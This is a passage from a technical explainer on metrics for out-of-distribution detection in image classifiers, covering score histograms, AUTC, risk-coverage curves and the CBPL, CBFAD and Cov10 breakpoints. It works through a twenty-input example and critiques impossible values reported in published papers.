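An AUROC of 1 means that every outlier scores higher than every inlier, but the gap between the two groups can still be tiny. The ROC and precision-recall curves depend only on the order of the scores, so they don't show how far apart the groups are. The 2019 framework therefore includes a third plot, which shows the two score distributions.

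### Same ranking, different gap

Replacing every anomaly score $s$ with $g(s)$, where $g$ is a strictly increasing function, changes neither detection curve, because the threshold $g(t)$ rejects exactly the inputs that $t$ rejected before. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) also proved the converse in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*. If two scores have the same AUROC for every possible pair of inlier and outlier distributions, one must be a strictly increasing function of the other.

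In the twenty-input example, the mean score is 0.43 for inliers and 0.80 for outliers. Dividing every score by 100 shrinks the difference between the means from 0.37 to 0.0037 without changing the AUROC or the average precision. Rounding the new scores to two decimals would leave only two distinct values.

Dividing by 100 is easy to undo, but other transformations also change the shape of the plot. A model's likelihood and log-likelihood rank images identically, yet if the log-likelihoods of two images differ by 100, their likelihoods differ by a factor of about $10^{43}$. The width of a gap therefore means little unless the reader knows which score is on the axis.

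### Reading the two histograms

To draw the plot, a tester divides the score axis into equal bins, counts the inliers and outliers in each, and divides each count by the size of its group. Without that division, the outliers would almost vanish from the plot at a prevalence of 1%. For A and B the result is:

| Anomaly score | Inliers | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05–0.20 | 27% | 0% |
| 0.25–0.40 | 27% | 0% |
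| 0.45–0.60 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.65–0.80 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.85–1.00 | 7% | 60% |

The TPR at a given threshold is the share of the outlier histogram to the right of that threshold, and the FPR is the corresponding share of the inlier histogram. The two histograms overlap between 0.50, the lowest outlier score, and 0.90, the highest inlier score. Any threshold in that range produces false positives, missed outliers or both.

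Testers can also use the overlap to choose which images to inspect. In the 2019 softmax test, Henriksson and colleagues noticed that many outliers scored below 0.4, meaning the network's confidence in its answer was above 60%. They suggested looking through those images to find out why the supervisor failed on them.

The tails of the score distributions matter more than the peaks because the right tail of the inliers produces false alarms and the left tail of the outliers produces misses. Thin tails, such as the one formed by the 22 most familiar-looking outliers in the softmax test, are hard to see on a linear vertical axis, so a logarithmic one helps.

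Sometimes most of the outliers score lower than the inliers, as with the house numbers that Nalisnick and colleagues gave to their generative models. Bitterwolf and colleagues offer an explanation. They proved that ranking images by their true likelihood is equivalent to using the best possible detector for telling the training data from uniform noise. There is little reason to expect such a detector to recognise photographs of other subjects as outliers. Reversing the score would improve the result on house numbers, but the supervisor would then accept noise.

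Outliers from different sources need separate histograms, because pooling them can hide a bad result. The AUROC of a pooled set is the weighted average of its parts' AUROCs. If 900 outliers have an AUROC of 1 and 100 have an AUROC of 0.5, the pooled figure is 0.95, even though the supervisor does no better than chance on the 100. A tester can't always spot such a group in the pooled histogram. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), several kinds of outlier all scored higher than the CIFAR-10 inliers, but their histograms overlapped heavily with one another under three scoring methods.

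### The autoencoder on fog and city streets

Henriksson and colleagues' second supervisor, a variational autoencoder, shows what separate histograms can add. They trained it on simulated images of sunny highway driving, shrunk to 320 by 192 pixels. They report 8,413 training images and 787 test images in the paper's text, but 7,629 and 788 in its table. They used the negative log-likelihood bound as the anomaly score and tested the autoencoder without a network for it to supervise.

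One set of outliers consisted of copies of the highway test images with fog added, and the other had 488 pictures of city streets. The autoencoder separated both sets perfectly from the original highway images, with AUROC, AUPRC, TPR05 and P95 all equal to 1 and FNR95 equal to 0. The share of inputs accepted when no outliers are accepted differed only because the outlier sets were of different sizes.

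The histograms, however, were clearly different. The city streets scored much closer to the sunny highways than the fog did, so Henriksson and colleagues concluded that the city streets were the harder outliers for this supervisor. The comparison is fair because one autoencoder produced all the scores on one scale. An increasing transformation could change the size of the two gaps but could not move the city scores past the fog scores.

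### Why the gap matters when scores drift

A supervisor's threshold is usually fixed before use, but scores can change afterwards, for example when the lens gets dirty or the sun is lower. The autoencoder's threshold could be almost anywhere in the wide gap below the fog scores and still work after a small change. In the narrower gap below the city scores, the same change might push some highway pictures above the threshold or some city pictures below it.

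Wu, Flach and Ferri (2007), in *An Improved Model Selection Heuristic for AUC*, illustrate the problem with two models and six inputs:

| | Scores of positives | Scores of negatives | AUROC | AUROC after positives drop by 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.0, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Model 2 | 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.0 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Model 1 ranks the inputs perfectly, but two of its positives score only just above its negatives. Model 2 makes one ranking mistake but has wider margins elsewhere, so it performs better after the drop.

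Drift can also make a supervisor worse without changing the AUROC. If every score in the twenty-input example rises by 0.10, the ranking stays the same, but a supervisor with a threshold of 0.80 now rejects six inputs instead of four. Both extra rejections are inliers, so false alarms rise from one to three.

### Measuring the gap with AUTC

The best-known attempt to turn the gap into a number for outlier detection is the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, proposed it after comparing nine imaginary detectors that had the same AUROC but different score distributions. Unlike AUROC, AUTC depends on the threshold values themselves. It takes the area under each error rate as the threshold $t$ runs from 0 to 1, and averages the two areas:

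$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\int_0^1 \text{FPR}(t)\,dt + \int_0^1 \text{FNR}(t)\,dt\right)$$

Here FNR is one minus the TPR. Lower values of AUTC are better, and all scores must lie between 0 and 1.

The integrals are easier than they look. An inlier with a score of 0.3 is a false positive at every threshold below 0.3, so it adds 0.3 to the total for inliers. The first integral is therefore the mean inlier score, and by the same reasoning the second is one minus the mean outlier score. For A and B,

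$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1 + 0.433 - 0.800}{2} \approx 0.317$$

AUTC is zero only if every inlier scores 0 and every outlier scores 1. It is 0.5 if the two groups have the same mean score.

In this example AUTC adds nothing to AUROC, because the twenty scores are evenly spaced. With such scores, AUTC always equals 0.75 minus half the AUROC, which is also Flach and colleagues' expected loss.

AUTC is more useful when AUROC has reached its maximum. The *AUTC* example in the documentation of pytorch-ood, a software library for outlier detection, compares 9,000 random inlier scores between 0 and 1 with 1,000 outlier scores between 2 and 3, and then with 1,000 between 10 and 11. The AUROC is 1 both times, but after the library rescales the scores, AUTC is 0.165 for the near outliers and 0.045 for the far ones.

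Wu and colleagues earlier proposed the scored AUC, which averages the difference in score over all positive-negative pairs and counts wrongly ordered pairs as zero. It is 0.47 for their Model 1, 0.54 for Model 2 and 0.39 for both A and B. They tested it on 11 small datasets with three learning methods, using a small validation set to choose among ten models. On 9 or 10 of the 11 datasets, depending on the method, choosing by scored AUC led to a higher AUROC on new data than choosing by AUROC itself. However, in *A Critical Analysis of Variants of the AUC*, Vanderlooy and Hüllermeier (2008) found in their own extensive tests that no such variant systematically beat plain AUROC.

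### The objection about scale

All these numbers depend on how a supervisor scales its scores. Squaring every score in the twenty-input example improves AUTC from 0.317 to 0.291, and taking square roots worsens it to 0.368, even though the supervisor can make the same decisions in all three cases.

Berrar (2014), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Ranking Measures With Respect to Robustness to Noise*, illustrates the objection with two models that both rank four inputs perfectly. One model's scores are closer to 0 and 1, but that doesn't make it better, because the other may be designed never to output a score below 0.4 or above 0.7. Comparing their scores directly assumes that both models use the same scale. In his experiments with noisy data, AUROC was also the most robust of the established measures he tested, which included scored AUC.

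The objection matters in practice for supervisors. With ten classes, the softmax score $1 - \max_k p_k$ can't exceed 0.9, so even a perfect softmax supervisor can't reach an AUTC of zero. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that AUTC is sensitive to such choices and that it conflicts with calibration, which requires predictions made with 70% confidence to be right 70% of the time. A calibrated network should have lower confidence on a blurry inlier, but any inlier score above zero worsens the AUTC.

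The autoencoder's score has no upper limit, so computing AUTC requires rescaling it to the range from 0 to 1. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics* shows that the library rescales using the lowest and highest scores in the test set, so a single extreme input can change the result. Rescaled this way, the twenty inputs give an AUTC of 0.307. If the most anomalous outlier scored 10 instead of 1, AUTC would worsen to 0.391, even though the supervisor would have flagged that outlier more clearly.

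*Bounded AUKS* (Zhang and Du, 2026) tests AUKS, a measure equivalent to AUTC, on ten models that find defects in photographs of manufactured goods. AUKS is the integral of TPR minus FPR over all thresholds, so AUTC is $(1-\text{AUKS})/2$ and the two measures rank models identically. The model ranked first by AUKS was sixth by AUROC on one of the paper's two datasets and ninth on the other. Zhang and Du attribute the difference to very high and very low thresholds, where the TPR and FPR are nearly equal and nobody would run the detector.

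The bounded version averages TPR minus FPR over a narrower range of thresholds, set from the inlier scores alone. The range runs from somewhat above the median inlier score to the score that an estimated 1% of inliers exceed. A single extreme outlier no longer matters. Multiplying all scores by a constant scales both limits equally, so the result stays the same, but squaring the scores still changes it. The evidence that the bounded version ranks models better is thin, since it rests largely on how a few detected defects look in pictures.

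AUTC seems safe for comparing outlier sets, such as fog and city streets, under one supervisor if the tester fixes the scale once instead of rescaling for each set. It is a poor way to choose between a softmax supervisor and an autoencoder, because their scores share only their direction.

### A third distribution for wrong inliers

Neither histogram shows which inliers the supervised network misclassifies. A and B therefore have identical histograms and the same AUTC. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, notes that AUTC by design does not measure whether the network classifies inliers correctly.

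The remedy is to split the inlier histogram in two. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, sketch such a plot, with separate distributions for correct inliers, wrong inliers and outliers. The counts for A and B are:

| Anomaly score | Correct inliers, A | Wrong inliers, A | Correct inliers, B | Wrong inliers, B | Outliers, A and B |
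|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05–0.20 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25–0.40 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.45–0.60 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.65–0.80 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.85–1.00 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Under A, the wrong inliers lie among the outliers. Under B, almost any threshold would accept them.

Softmax supervisors tend to resemble A. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) studied 56 networks with the same architecture, all trained on ImageNet but in different ways. With the maximum softmax probability as the score, the AUROC for outliers was 90.7% against correct inliers but 67.7% against wrong inliers. The corresponding figures are 95% and 53% for A, and 83% and 100% for B.

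The third histogram also helps explain why one supervisor has a better AUROC than another. Xia and Bouganis point out that a new score can improve outlier detection by moving outliers away from the correct inliers, or by moving wrong inliers closer to the correct ones. With only two histograms, both changes look like better separation.

The third histogram requires no new data, since testers already have labels for their inlier test images. The CIFAR-10 network in the 2019 softmax test was 91.9% accurate, so it misclassified about 810 of its 10,000 inliers, which is enough for a histogram.

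## Risk-coverage curves: errors that remain after rejection

Splitting the inlier histogram shows where the network's mistakes lie on the score axis, but an engineer mostly wants to know how often the network will be wrong on the inputs that the supervisor accepts. The risk-coverage curve gives this error rate for every threshold. Of the four plots in the 2019 framework, it is the only one that depends on the network's answers as well as the supervisor's scores.

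### From Chow's reject option to deep networks

In 1957, long before deep learning, Chow wrote about recognition systems that can decline to answer, and did so again in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of $t < 1$. If the system knows the probability $p$ that its best answer is right, accepting the input has an expected loss of $1-p$, so it should reject whenever $1-p$ is greater than $t$.

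The error rate of this rule follows from its reject rate alone. As $t$ rises, the system begins to accept inputs that it used to reject, and the inputs it begins to accept at exactly $t$ are wrong with probability $t$. If $R(\tau)$ is the share of inputs rejected when a rejection costs $\tau$, adding up these slices gives

$$E(t) = -\int_0^t \tau \, dR(\tau)$$

The calculation needs no labelled data, but it does need correct probabilities. A softmax output of 91% on random noise isn't one.

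El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, dropped the costs and studied which combinations of error rate and acceptance rate a learner can achieve. They called this the risk-coverage trade-off. If some classifier in a known family is always right, a learner can avoid errors by keeping every classifier in the family that fits the training data and accepting an input only when all of them agree on it. The perfect classifier is one of those kept, so an accepted answer can't be wrong. For a finite family, the guaranteed upper limit on the share of rejected inputs shrinks in proportion to one over the number of training examples. For an infinite family, such as all linear classifiers, a learner that must never err has to reject every input under some distributions.

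Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, brought the trade-off to deep networks. They preferred it to Chow's costs because in many applications, such as an autopilot that disengages, nobody can specify the costs. Their method takes a trained network and a confidence score, usually the top softmax probability, and looks for the threshold that accepts the most inputs while keeping the error rate below a chosen target. For each threshold, it calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be, given the number of errors among the accepted examples. A binary search keeps the number of thresholds small (13 for 5,000 examples).

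This method was tested on CIFAR-10 with VGG16, a 16-layer network that was 93.5% accurate. Half of the 10,000 test images were used to set the threshold and the other half to check it. With a target of 1% error, the network accepted 78.6% of the images and was wrong on 0.92% of those. The true error rate has at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding the calculated limit, provided that new inputs come from the same source as the ones used to set the threshold. The test included no outliers, so the guarantee does not cover the inputs that engineers want a supervisor to catch.

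Later papers still use this formulation. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, distinguish two versions of the problem, one that fixes the risk and maximises coverage and one that fixes the coverage and minimises risk. They compared 18 methods on 44 datasets and found that none was clearly best. Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026), in *When should we trust the annotation?*, use the 2017 method to decide which computer identifications of molecules to accept automatically and which to set aside, for instance for an expert.

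### Coverage and two kinds of risk

Suppose that $N$ inputs arrive, that the supervisor accepts $A$ of them, and that the network's output is wrong on $F$ of the accepted ones. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{A}{N}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{F}{A}, \qquad \text{generalised risk} = \frac{F}{N}$$

Selective risk is the number of accepted failures divided by the number of accepted inputs, while generalised risk is the same number of failures divided by the number of all inputs. Generalised risk therefore equals selective risk multiplied by coverage, and is lower than selective risk unless the supervisor accepts every input or accepts no failures.

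Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, introduced the term "generalised risk" and used a medical example to distinguish it from selective risk. For a patient whose scan the system has accepted, the relevant measure is selective risk, the probability that an accepted answer is wrong. Generalised risk is the probability that a newly arriving scan will both pass the supervisor and get a wrong answer. The quantity is older than the term, since Chow's $E(t)$ is also a share of all inputs. Traub and colleagues recommend selective risk for describing a system at one threshold and generalised risk for averaging over many thresholds, as single-number summaries of the curve do.

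A supervisor that rejects nearly everything can have a very low generalised risk even if half the answers it accepts are wrong. Selective risk doesn't have this problem, but it can rise when the supervisor rejects a correct answer, even though no more errors get through.

Neither formula defines what counts as a failure when the input is an outlier. In the 2019 framework, Henriksson and colleagues count every accepted outlier as an error, whatever the network outputs. The network can then be right only on inliers, so if its accuracy on inliers is $a$ and inliers make up a share $s$ of the test set, the risk at full coverage is $1 - a s$, regardless of the supervisor.

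### Drawing A's curve by hand

In the twenty-input example, the network fails on 8 inputs: 5 outliers and 3 wrong inliers. The curve for supervisor A starts at full coverage and moves left as A rejects inputs one by one, beginning with the most anomalous. The table omits steps where nothing of interest happens.

| Inputs accepted | Coverage | Accepted failures | Selective risk | Generalised risk |
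|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 8 | 40% | 40% |
| 18 | 90% | 6 | 33% | 30% |
| 17 | 85% | 5 | 29% | 25% |
| 16 | 80% | 4 | 25% | 20% |
| 15 | 75% | 3 | 20% | 15% |
| 14 | 70% | 2 | 14% | 10% |
| 13 | 65% | 1 | 7.7% | 5% |
| 10 | 50% | 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 9 | 45% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 5% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Plotting coverage on the horizontal axis and selective risk on the vertical gives the risk-coverage curve. The right end is at 40%, as the formula predicts ($1 - 0.8 \times 0.75$). A's first seven rejections are all failures, and they bring the risk down to 7.7%. (B has the same right end but a very different curve, because it accepts the wrong inliers early.)

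The next three rejected inputs are correct inliers. Rejecting them raises the selective risk back to 10%, because the one remaining failure, the outlier at rank 10, is now a larger share of a smaller group. Generalised risk stays at 5%. A stricter threshold therefore lowers selective risk only if the inputs it rejects are more likely to be failures than those it keeps. Henriksson and colleagues observed a steadily falling curve in their softmax test and thought this was to be expected, since every outlier counts as an error. Outliers also count as errors in A's curve, but it still rises over these three rejections.

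The left end of the curve shows how the network performs on the inputs that the supervisor scores as least anomalous. Supervisor A accepts nine inputs before its first failure, so its curve ends at a risk of zero. This end is the least reliable part of the curve because it is based on the fewest inputs. Zero failures among nine accepted inputs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true risk as high as 28%, because $(1 - 0.28)^9$ is about 0.05. At a coverage of exactly zero, selective risk is zero divided by zero and therefore undefined, so "risk at zero coverage" in a paper refers to the risk at the lowest coverage plotted.

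### Three breakpoints

Papers on supervisors usually report a few points from the curve. Three of them are coverages.

CBPL, the coverage breakpoint at performance level, is the largest coverage at which the network regains the accuracy it had on inliers alone. The network in the example is right on 80% of the inliers, so the selective risk on accepted inputs can be at most 20%. A meets this limit at a coverage of 75%.

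CBFAD, the coverage breakpoint at full anomaly detection, is the largest coverage at which the detector accepts no outliers. A's most familiar-looking outlier is at rank 10, so its CBFAD is 9 out of 20, or 45%. CBFAD does not take the network's answers into account.

Cov10 is the largest coverage at which the risk, the error rate on accepted inputs, is at most 10%. For A it is 65%. A's risk is also exactly 10% at 50% coverage, but Cov10 is the larger of the two coverages.

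CBPL and Cov10 both fix the risk and maximise the coverage, which is the first problem that Pugnana and colleagues describe. They differ only in the target risk, which CBPL takes from the network and Cov10 sets to the same value for every network.

CBFAD depends on a single input, the most ordinary-looking outlier. If that outlier looked more ordinary than every inlier, CBFAD would be zero, even if the supervisor caught all the others. A larger sample of outliers is more likely to contain such a case, so CBFAD tends to fall as testers add outliers. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2019), the group's first follow-up, omits CBFAD because CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet share some classes and nobody could expect a supervisor to separate them fully.

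### The 2019 softmax test

The softmax supervisor's test used 10,000 CIFAR-10 images as inliers and 10,000 Tiny ImageNet images as outliers. The network was a VGG16 with 91.9% accuracy on the inliers. Henriksson and colleagues report all seven of their metrics for this test, and the last column converts the values into image counts where possible.

| Measure | Value | In images |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.857 | |
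| AUPRC | 0.836 | |
| TPR05 | 0.284 | 2,840 outliers rejected along with 500 inliers |
| P95 | 0.623 | 9,500 outliers rejected along with about 5,750 inliers |
| FNR95 | 0.0022 | 22 outliers accepted along with 500 inliers |
| CBPL | 0.2264 | 4,528 of 20,000 accepted |
| CBFAD | 0 | no threshold accepts inliers alone |

The supervisor looks fairly good by AUROC but much worse by CBPL. To get the network back to 91.9% accuracy, it has to reject more than three quarters of all images. The 4,528 images it accepts include about 4,160 of the network's 9,190 right answers, so it discards about 55% of them. The network's answers on the accepted images are still wrong 8.1% of the time, the same error rate it had on CIFAR-10 without a supervisor.

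Two years earlier, Geifman and El-Yaniv had used the same kind of network, dataset and score without outliers, and thresholding the softmax kept 78.6% of the images at an error of 0.92%. With as many outliers as inliers, it kept 22.6% at an error of 8.1%. The two networks weren't identical, but the outliers surely account for most of the difference. Half of all inputs is a large share for outliers, though, and the rule counts even correctly labelled outliers as errors.

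At full coverage the risk is $1 - 0.919 \times 0.5$, or about 54%. It falls steadily as the supervisor gets stricter, but it never reaches zero. At the threshold used for FNR95, the supervisor accepts only the 500 most familiar-looking inliers, but it also accepts 22 outliers. The risk at this coverage of 2.6% is therefore at least 22 out of 522, or 4.2%, and higher if any of those 500 inliers are misclassified.

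Henriksson and colleagues concluded that the top softmax probability doesn't reflect the true chance of being correct, and they cited work on calibration. Poor calibration probably contributes, but the risk-coverage curve can't show it because, like the detection curves, it depends only on the order of the scores. Better calibrated scores in the same order would leave it unchanged. The left end of the curve does show a ranking error, in which the supervisor rates some failures as normal as any image in the test. Geifman and El-Yaniv made a similar point in defence of softmax, which they thought could rank predictions well even if its outputs were poor probabilities.

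Rounding may also contribute. In 32-bit arithmetic, a softmax probability extremely close to 1 rounds to exactly 1. Every image affected gets an anomaly score of exactly zero, so no threshold can separate these images from one another. If one of them is an outlier, CBFAD is zero.

### Why CBPL can't exceed the inlier share

A's CBPL is 75%, which equals the share of inliers in the example and is provably the highest CBPL possible here.

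Let the test contain $I$ inliers among $N$ inputs. The network is right on $aI$ inputs in total, because it is right on a share $a$ of the inliers and every outlier counts as an error. Suppose the supervisor accepts $A$ inputs and the network is right on at least a share $a$ of those. Then

$$a A \;\le\; \text{right answers accepted} \;\le\; a I$$

Dividing by $a$ gives $A \le I$, and dividing by $N$ gives

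$$\text{CBPL} \le \frac{I}{N}$$

In words, the network has only enough right answers to reach accuracy $a$ on a group as large as the inliers.

A supervisor can reach the CBPL ceiling even if it accepts some outliers, as long as it accepts every correct answer and no more failures than there are wrong inliers. At a coverage of 75%, A accepts all 12 correct inliers and three failures, two of which are outliers. These two outliers take the place of two wrong inliers, which leaves CBPL unchanged. A perfect CBPL therefore doesn't prove that the supervisor rejects outliers.

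By the same argument, coverage at any error target $e$ is at most $a s / (1-e)$, where $s$ is again the inlier share. For A, the limit on Cov10 is $0.8 \times 0.75 / 0.9$, or 66.7%. A's Cov10 of 65% is the highest value possible with twenty inputs.

CBFAD has the same ceiling as CBPL for a simpler reason, since a group without outliers can't be larger than the set of inliers. This explains why the highway autoencoder's CBFAD was 0.5 with fog as the outliers and 0.62 with city streets. It separated both sets perfectly, and with perfect separation CBFAD is simply the inlier share:

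$$\frac{788}{788 + 787} \approx 0.50, \qquad \frac{788}{788 + 488} \approx 0.62$$

The city streets have the higher value, although they were the harder outliers. CBPL did not apply to this test, because the autoencoder had no network to supervise.

For the same reason, breakpoints from tests with different proportions of outliers are not comparable. A tester can divide CBPL by the inlier share, which gives 100% for A and 45% for the softmax supervisor, but this corrects only for the effect of the proportions on the ceiling. How far a supervisor falls below the ceiling also depends on the proportions. If outliers made up 1% of the inputs instead of 25%, with the same scores and the same network, A's CBPL would rise from 75% to 93%, because A would need to reject only about 7% of inputs to get back to 80% accuracy. Most of that rise is unrelated to the supervisor, because with so few outliers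 the network is already 79.2% accurate at full coverage.

Marking the inlier share on the coverage axis shows the coverage ceiling. *On Improving Validity of Deep Neural Networks in Safety Critical Applications* (Henriksson, 2020) does something similar, using a red area on the risk-coverage plot to mark the outliers added to the test.

### Published values above the ceiling

Later papers by the same group contain CBPL values that are impossible under its definition. The first follow-up again used CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet in equal numbers, so CBPL can't exceed 50%, but two of its twelve values are 50.4% and 50.9%. The extended study tested three supervisors on four networks and three sets of outliers, always with 10,000 inliers and 10,000 outliers. Five of its 36 values are above 50%, and the highest is 52.9%, for the ODIN supervisor on a 28-layer network with random noise as the outliers.

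Cov10 has the same problem. In a balanced test, even a flawless network can't exceed $0.5/0.9$, or 55.6%, but three of the published values are higher, with a maximum of 57.0%.

Rejecting wrong inliers as well as outliers can't raise the coverage above 50%, although Henriksson and colleagues explained the values above 50% this way in the extended study and read them as good news. The proof above already allows the supervisor to reject any inputs, including every wrong inlier. Rejecting a wrong inlier makes room for one other failure, so it can bring the coverage back up to 50% but never past it. Correct answers on outliers can't explain the excess either, at least where the outliers were noise or house numbers, since CIFAR-10 has no class for them.

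Some values below 50% also look too high. To catch 95% of the Tiny ImageNet outliers, ODIN on the 121-layer DenseNet had to reject 55.75% of the inliers. It then accepts 4,425 inliers and 500 outliers, a coverage of 24.6%, and the network is right on at most 89.8% of these inputs. Every network in the study was more than 90% accurate on inliers, so matching that accuracy requires a stricter threshold. The published CBPL is 43.3%, but it should be below 24.6% unless the risk happens to be lower at some looser threshold.

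The study also says that CBPL values of 38% to 43.5% on Tiny ImageNet mean that the supervisors rejected 13% to 24% of the inliers. This is correct only if every accepted image was an inlier. But these CBPL values come from the most accurate version of each network, on which every supervisor had to reject at least 46% of the inliers to catch 95% of the outliers. The accepted images must therefore include many outliers.

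One possible cause is that the calculation divides the accepted failures by all inputs, and so compares generalised risk with the target instead of selective risk. In A's table, this moves the 20% target from 15 accepted inputs to 16 and raises the breakpoint from 75% to 80%. The four failures among those 16 inputs are 20% of all inputs but 25% of the accepted ones, so the network hasn't regained its accuracy at the 80% breakpoint.

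This version has a higher ceiling. The supervisor can accept all $a s N$ right answers and up to $(1-a) N$ failures, which makes the largest possible coverage

$$a s + (1 - a)$$

The ceiling for A is 80%, and A reaches it. The network that produced the two high values in the first follow-up was 86.1% accurate, which gives a ceiling of 56.9%. The 52.9% in the extended study would be possible if that network's accuracy was at most 94.2%. ODIN separated the noise from the inliers almost perfectly in that case (its AUROC was 99.8%), so a value close to the ceiling is expected. The high Cov10 values are also consistent with this.

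Henriksson and colleagues reported a CBPL of 22.6% in 2019, which does not come from dividing failures by all inputs. When the softmax supervisor catches 95% of the outliers, it accepts about 4,750 images, or 23.8%. Even if these included all 810 misclassified inliers along with the 500 missed outliers, there would be at most 1,310 failures, or 6.6% of all inputs. That is already below the 8.1% target, so CBPL would be at least 23.8%. Selective risk, which divides by accepted inputs, would require a coverage below 23.8%, as reported, but the roughly 220 images between the two coverages would have to include more than 130 failures. That seems like a lot for a part of the ranking where most images are inliers.

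If the calculation did change between papers, that would also explain why the first follow-up found a higher CBPL despite a lower AUROC. In it, Henriksson and colleagues tested a softmax supervisor on another VGG16 network, with an accuracy of 91.95%, against the same outliers. The AUROC was 0.814, compared with 0.857 in the original test, but the CBPL was 46.0%, about twice the original value.

None of the papers confirms this explanation, and they define CBPL in words, without a formula. The extended study also mentions unnamed networks with more than 95% accuracy, for which even the higher ceiling is below 52.5%. The first follow-up defines CBPL as regaining "similar" accuracy, so a loose target could have contributed, but the tolerance would have to be about five percentage points to explain 52.9%.

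The results table in the first follow-up seems to have the P95 and FNR95 headings swapped. For example, it lists a P95 of 0.0045, but precision at 95% recall can't be lower than 49% (9,500 out of 19,500) in a balanced test.

Until someone recomputes these values from the scores, it seems safest not to compare the original CBPL with the later ones. The problem doesn't affect the AUROC or FPR95 values, which don't use the network's answers. It matters more for CBPL than it would for most measures because the risk-coverage curve is supposed to connect supervisors to safety requirements, as it does in Henriksson's doctoral thesis. An engineer who relied on the 52.9% figure would expect an accuracy that the network can't deliver at that coverage.

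### The penalty for accurate networks

Even if every published value were right, CBPL would have another weakness. A better network can get a worse CBPL because its better performance sets a stricter target.

Suppose engineers retrain the network in the example so that it gets all 15 inliers right, while A's ranking of inliers and outliers stays the same. The five outliers are then the only failures left.

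| | Network right on 12 of 15 inliers | Network right on all 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk at full coverage | 40% | 25% |
| Target risk for CBPL | 20% | 0% |
| CBPL | 75% | 45% |
| Cov10 | 65% | 65% |
| Coverage at 15% error | 70% | 80% |

The new network is at least as safe at every threshold, but its CBPL drops from 75% to 45%. Coverage falls because the network's better performance sets a target of zero risk, which supervisor A can meet only by rejecting every outlier.

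Published results show the same pattern. In the first follow-up, CBPL with the softmax supervisor was 50.4% for the least accurate network (86.1% accuracy) and 41.8% for the most accurate (94.6%), even though AUROC was higher for the latter (0.875 against 0.805). Henriksson and colleagues attribute the drop in coverage to the smaller margin for error. The doubts about how they calculated CBPL don't matter much here, because the ceiling for generalised risk also falls as accuracy rises.

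They added Cov10 in the extended study because, they said, it made little sense to penalise a network for performing well. They chose 10% because all of their final networks had error rates below 10% on inliers. With this fixed target, coverage rose with accuracy instead of falling. In the twenty-input example, Cov10 stays at 65% for both networks because accepting the outlier at rank 14 would push the error above 10%, but a 15% target gives the better network higher coverage.

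A network that is wrong on more than 10% of inliers can meet a fixed target of 10% risk only if the supervisor rejects some of those mistakes, and a supervisor that only detects outliers may never do so. A lenient target can also hide differences between supervisors at the low risks that matter for safety. For a car that processes ten images a second, a selective risk of 10% at 50% coverage means one accepted wrong answer every two seconds.

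## Why equal detection curves can hide opposite effects on the network

Supervisors A and B in the twenty-input example have the same ROC curve, precision-recall curve, and inlier and outlier histograms. But the network regains its 80% accuracy at 75% coverage with A and only at 5% coverage with B. The difference comes entirely from how A and B score the three inliers that the network misclassifies, which none of those plots distinguishes from the other inliers.

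### B's risk-coverage curve

B's curve parts from A's as soon as the rejections reach the inliers.

| Inputs accepted | Coverage | Failures accepted, A | Risk, A | Failures accepted, B | Risk, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 8 | 40% | 8 | 40% |
| 17 | 85% | 5 | 29% | 6 | 35% |
| 15 | 75% | 3 | 20% | 5 | 33% |
| 13 | 65% | 1 | 7.7% | 4 | 31% |
| 10 | 50% | 1 | 10% | 4 | 40% |
| 9 | 45% | 0 | 0% | 3 | 33% |
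| 4 | 20% | 0 | 0% | 1 | 25% |
| 1 | 5% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

B's first seven rejections are four outliers and three correct inliers, so its risk falls only to 31%. Once B has rejected half of the inputs, the risk is back at 40%, the same as with no supervisor. B meets the 20% target only when it accepts a single input, the correct inlier at rank 1. If the inputs at ranks 1 and 2 were swapped, B's CBPL would be zero.

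A supervisor could easily behave like B. An autoencoder doesn't use the network's output, so its scores need not be higher on inputs the network gets wrong. A Mahalanobis supervisor uses the network's features, but if the network mistakes a cat for a typical dog, the picture's features lie close to the dog average and the anomaly score is low.

### Splitting the AUROC into pairs

The AUROC counts pairs of inputs, so the difference between A and B must lie in which pairs it counts. Let $O$, $C$ and $W$ be the anomaly scores of a random outlier, a random correct inlier and a random wrong inlier. If the network is right on a share $a$ of the inliers, a random inlier is correct with probability $a$ and wrong with probability $1-a$, so

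$$\text{outlier AUROC} = a\,P(O > C) + (1-a)\,P(O > W)$$

with ties counting as half. The second term rewards a supervisor for scoring the network's mistakes as more normal than outliers. The failure AUROC drops this term, because outliers and wrong inliers are now on the same side, and compares wrong inliers with correct ones instead:

$$\text{failure AUROC} = w\,P(O > C) + (1-w)\,P(W > C)$$

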